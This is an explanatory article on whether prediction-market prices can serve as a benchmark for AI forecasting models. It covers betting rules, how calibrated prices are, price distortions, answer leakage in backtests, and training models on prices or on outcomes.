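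Gu and colleagues prove that a trader can avoid this by betting in proportion to the disagreement with the price. In the example, the model would buy four times as many contracts on the first question as on each of the others, and would expect a profit. If the model's forecast is f and the price is q, the rule for a yes-or-no question is to buy 2(f − q) Yes contracts, or No contracts when f is lower. Then

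Expected profit = (market's expected Brier score − model's) + (f − q)² − cost of moving the price

A model that is more accurate than the market will make money on average if the squared difference between its forecast and the market price covers the trading costs.

The squared term also allows a less accurate forecaster to profit. If the price is $0.50, the true chance is 60% and the model's forecast is 90%, the model's error is three times the market's, but the Yes contract is still worth buying. In simulations by Gu and colleagues, one version of GPT-5.5 scored worse than the price and still returned 16.8% with this rule. A profit therefore doesn't prove that a model forecasts better than the market, and a loss may come from the betting rule.

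Gu and colleagues also tried the method with real money on Kalshi in April and May 2026. Over 26 days, Gemini 3 turned $200 into about $361 after paying $26 in fees, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. The test shows the method can work with real spreads and fees, but 129 markets in less than a month are too few to show that the model had a lasting advantage over the traders.

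## When can a market price stand in for the truth?

A market price is a good enough substitute for the truth when researchers want to separate weak forecasters from competent ones. They cannot use it to show that a model forecasts better than the traders, because a model scored against the price loses points whenever it corrects one of the traders' mistakes.

### Price, probability and outcome

A question resolves to 1 or 0. Before then, the event has a true probability that nobody observes, and the market price is the traders' estimate of it. Scoring forecasts against outcomes is fair but noisy, since one unlucky result can make a good forecast look bad. Scoring against prices removes that noise and can be done before the question resolves, but it treats the traders' errors as correct.

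ForecastBench's early scoring of unresolved questions had this flaw. In the earlier example of an event with a true chance of 60% and a price of $0.50, a forecaster who copied the price would have scored better than one who correctly said 60%.

More generally, let d be the model's forecast minus the true probability, and e the price minus the true probability. The model's squared distance from the price is then

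(d − e)² = d² + e² − 2de

The researcher wants to know d². The term e² is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The last term can distort the ranking because it improves a model's score when the model errs in the same direction as the traders. If a model's errors are unrelated to the traders' errors, this term averages close to zero over many questions, and scoring against the price ranks models correctly. But models use much of the same news as traders, and sometimes the price itself, so their errors are probably correlated.

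Large differences in skill still show up despite this problem. Suppose the price is typically off by 5 percentage points, one model by 10 and another by 30. The better model will be 5 to 15 points from the price and the worse one 25 to 35, depending on whether each model's error is in the same direction as the price's. But two models that are off by 4 and 6 points could be ranked in either order.

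### How accurate are the prices?

In October 2026, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of about one million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The questions covered twelve subject areas and had horizons from hours to years. According to the abstract, quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, the forecasts were calibrated, meaning that events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time. The study also found systematic over- and underestimates in some "highly consequential areas".

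Those results pool four platforms. For Polymarket alone, The Stochastic Parrot's *Polymarket's longshots are underpriced, not overpriced* (2026) analyzes 1,493 high-volume markets. The analysis is automated and carries less weight than a journal article. Prices a week before closing matched outcomes closely overall, except that contracts priced below $0.10 cost $0.0112 on average but won 2.44% of the time. Correcting that error would improve the Brier score on those contracts by only about 0.0002, although a trader who bought them all would have more than doubled their money before costs.

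A group of prices can be calibrated even if every price in it is wrong. If 100 contracts trade at $0.60, and half have a true chance of 80% and half have a true chance of 40%, about 60 will pay out. The prices are calibrated, but each is off by 20 points. A forecaster who could tell the two halves apart would have an expected Brier score of 0.20, against 0.24 for the market. Decker (2026) gives a more extreme example from sports in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* A market that gave every team a 50% chance in every game would be calibrated but provide no information.

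Market prices beat other forecasts on some subjects and lose to them on others. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) studied Kalshi markets for seven American cities. After one hour of trading, the forecast implied by their prices had a typical error about 10% smaller than that of the best public weather forecast. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) found that Polymarket traders did worse than simple baselines on questions that included weekly flu hospitalizations. The market price is therefore a much weaker benchmark for a model forecasting flu than for one forecasting tomorrow's temperature.

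### The 2026 Senate races

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters' forecasts with Polymarket's prices on 16 races, using data from the day before the election. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101. Good Judgment published these scores while Alaska was still counting votes, assuming that the Democrat Mary Peltola would win. The scores stand because she did win, with 50.2% of first-choice votes, according to Huang's *Results in Alaska’s 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (2026).

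Five races account for the whole lead. The last column, calculated from the published forecasts, shows how much larger Polymarket's squared error was:

| Race | Superforecasters' chance for the Democrat | Polymarket's chance for the Democrat | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
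| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |

Democrats won all five. Gains and losses in the other eleven races roughly canceled out. If the Republican had won Iowa, the superforecasters' average lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004.

Sixteen races in one election are also far fewer than sixteen independent tests, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. They reached 56 Senate seats, by the Associated Press count in Hanson (2026), *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, and 255 to 260 House seats, according to Morris (2026), *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. A forecaster slightly more optimistic than the traders about Democrats in general would have gained in many races from that one correct judgment.

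Good Judgment's commercial interest matters here too. Good Judgment makes a similar comparison in *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, on central bank decisions, where the superforecasters' average daily score was 0.135 and Polymarket's was 0.159. These averages cover 1,756 daily forecasts but only 25 meetings, and forecasts for the same meeting change little from day to day.

A *New York Times* analysis without that commercial interest, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that for most of the midterm campaign, prediction markets did no better than election forecasts based on polls and similar data. They did better close to Election Day, when the polls were out of date. The result of a comparison can therefore depend on its date. In Kansas, Polymarket gave the eventual winner a 38% chance eight days before the vote and 53% on the last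 day, while the superforecasters moved only from 52% to 55%.

### What distorts prices and outcomes

Thin trading makes the market easier to beat. *Crowd Prediction Systems* reports an experiment comparing two kinds of market, with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. People traded with each other through an order book in one, as on Polymarket, while a program always offered to buy and sell in the other. The order-book market was less accurate, especially on new questions and those with few traders. A model tested against thinly traded contracts, like many of those in FABENCH, may therefore look better than it is.

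Requiring a high trading volume does not reliably solve this. Decker found no general tendency for markets with more money in them to be more accurate, though this may be because popular questions are harder. To account for that, he looked at what happened when traders won a bet by luck and spent the winnings on other markets they followed. The extra money changed neither the price nor its accuracy in the short run. Volume can also be faked through wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to make a market look busy. This can get a neglected market past a researcher's volume filter without changing its price, which again makes the model look better than it is.

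A single rich trader can move the price. DL News reported on a study that blamed Polymarket's lack of position limits for prices that sometimes reflected one person's beliefs, and it had earlier covered a trader who bet $26 million on Donald Trump. Someone who bets that much may be confident rather than trying to manipulate the market. Either way, a bet that pushes the price away from the true probability misleads a model that relies on the price and helps one that cannot see it.

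Insider information can make a market price more accurate than any forecast based on public information. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) recounts that bets on María Corina Machado surged hours before she won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2025, and that Norwegian officials investigated. Some of those traders may have known the result. Comparing the model with prices from several earlier times would show whether the market's lead depends on a late jump.

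The recorded outcome can itself be wrong. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, lists manipulated temperature readings among recent scandals around Kalshi and Polymarket. A false reading lowers the score of anyone who forecast the real weather, and it makes the market look more accurate if the people responsible have already traded on it.

Disputed resolutions are a more ordinary problem. *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of power. The rules also counted him as out of power if he was prevented from fulfilling his duties, which, read literally, might include being stuck in an elevator for half an hour. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved markets wrongly or controversially.

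One bad resolution can distort a comparison between a model and the market. If a model gives 98% to an event that happened but Polymarket resolves the question as No, the model's squared error is 0.96 instead of almost zero, which adds about 0.01 to its average over 100 questions. If the price was also $0.98, the market's error rises by the same amount and the gap between them doesn't change. But traders who study the rules may expect a dispute. If they had lowered the price to $0.60, the bad resolution would make the model's average error about 0.006 worse relative to the market's, roughly the size of the leads in the Polymarket and Kalshi comparison by Gu and colleagues. Researchers can reduce this bias by giving models the full rules and reporting results with and without disputed markets.

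### When good prices still make a bad comparison

Comparing a model's forecasts with a market price doesn't test the model's skill if the model can look up the price, even if the price is perfectly accurate. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast Federal Reserve rate decisions about as well as the market. According to the system's explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and CME FedWatch, which derives probabilities from interest-rate futures, as its starting points.

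Blocking sites that publish market odds helps, but news articles quote the odds too. Paleka and colleagues propose giving every model the past market price and measuring how much it improves on that price, so a model that only copies the price gets no credit. ForecastBench's copier line applies the same idea to freeze values.

The way questions are selected for a backtest can reveal their answers, as with the question about civil war in Sudan before 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in another dataset, by Tao and colleagues, were trivial for a model that knew the collection date. Keeping only questions for which both Yes and No could have been confirmed by that date solves this problem, but it excludes many long-term questions.

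Leakage through training data is harder to measure. Researchers usually compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, and suspect leakage if it does better on the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried a version of this check on five models, using only ForecastBench questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so the outcomes could not have been in the training data. Four of the models still did significantly better on the older questions, relative to the crowd's forecasts, because models know more about the period near their cutoff and that knowledge becomes outdated.

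Even slight leakage can greatly reduce a model's measured error. Suppose a forecast made without leakage would be 40% for an event that then happens, a squared error of 0.36. If a vague memory of later news moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome removes a fraction w(2 − w) of its squared error.

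Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to estimate leakage. One is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since ordinary knowledge should fade gradually. The other is to compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. Both depend on assumptions. The second, for example, assumes that the two models' knowledge fades at the same rate. They found one sign of leakage concentrated at a cutoff. In five other cases that the usual check had flagged, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested.

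The subjects of the questions limit what any score can show. Sports questions made up just over half of Polymarket's share of ForecastBench's early question bank. Paleka and colleagues also list 188 questions on politics and 154 on economics and business, but only 15 on science and technology and 3 on health. A high average on such a set is weak evidence of skill at forecasting epidemics. Researchers can write new questions from news reports to cover neglected subjects, but the news mostly reports things that happened, which can again give away the answers. Reporting scores separately for each subject avoids that problem if each has enough questions.

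### Training on prices or on outcomes

Researchers also choose between prices and outcomes when they train models to forecast. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) rewarded small Qwen models for matching the prices of Polymarket's 512 highest-volume markets. Each model received the question, its rules and a short news summary written by another model.

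The reward was the negative cross-entropy between the forecast f and the price q, which is q ln f + (1 − q) ln(1 − f). Higher is better. These are the average scores, with an untrained Claude model for comparison:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |

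All three model sizes stopped improving at about the same level. Levy concludes that the short summaries limited them. In one example that supports this, a summary wrongly implied that a market on the Israel–Iran ceasefire had resolved Yes, and a trained model answered 100% when the price was $0.006. But the score itself may explain part of the plateau. Even a model that matched every price would score about −0.33 on contracts at $0.10 and −0.69 on contracts at $0.50, so the trained models may have had little room left to improve.

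In a note added in October 2026, Levy disclosed that 8 of the 1,024 summaries (one short and one long for each of 512 markets) contained the current Polymarket price or a figure close to it. Four of these were among the short summaries used for the main results. Levy calculates that these four could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, while the leads over Claude are 0.2 to 0.3. That calculation averages their effect over all 512 markets, but the validation set had only 128. If all four were in that set, the limit would be about 0.16, still smaller than the leads.

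A small model trained on prices can learn to draw roughly the conclusions that traders draw from the same news, and it may smooth out random errors in individual prices. But this training cannot teach the model to correct a bias that the traders share, because reproducing the bias earns the highest reward. Levy measured success by closeness to the price, so the results do not show whether the trained models predicted outcomes better than Claude did.

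Outcomes carry no such bias, but each one is a noisy training signal. If an event has a 60% chance, an answer of 100% gets a higher reward than the correct answer of 60% six times out of ten. Levy tested the effect with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model was rewarded based on the true answer, and another based on a random Yes or No, with the true answer as the percentage chance of Yes. The first got about 75% of problems right and the second about 65%, which was slightly below a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

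Levy also trained models on the outcomes of real questions from Manifold and Metaculus, and the models ended up answering 50% to every question. This is weaker evidence against training on outcomes than it first seemed, because these runs used different questions and a different source of information from the Polymarket runs. They also used a version of the training method that divides rewards by their spread within each question, which later research found harms calibration. Levy acknowledges in a 2026 note that this weakens the results.

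Turtel and colleagues dropped that step in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on outcomes alone and combined seven of its forecasts per question, reaching a Brier score of about 0.19 and matching OpenAI's o1. Levy describes their results as weaker than those from training on prices, but the two projects used different tests, so comparing their scores does not show which signal is better. Training on outcomes required far more data. Turtel and colleagues used about 110,000 questions, most of them synthetic, while Levy used 512.
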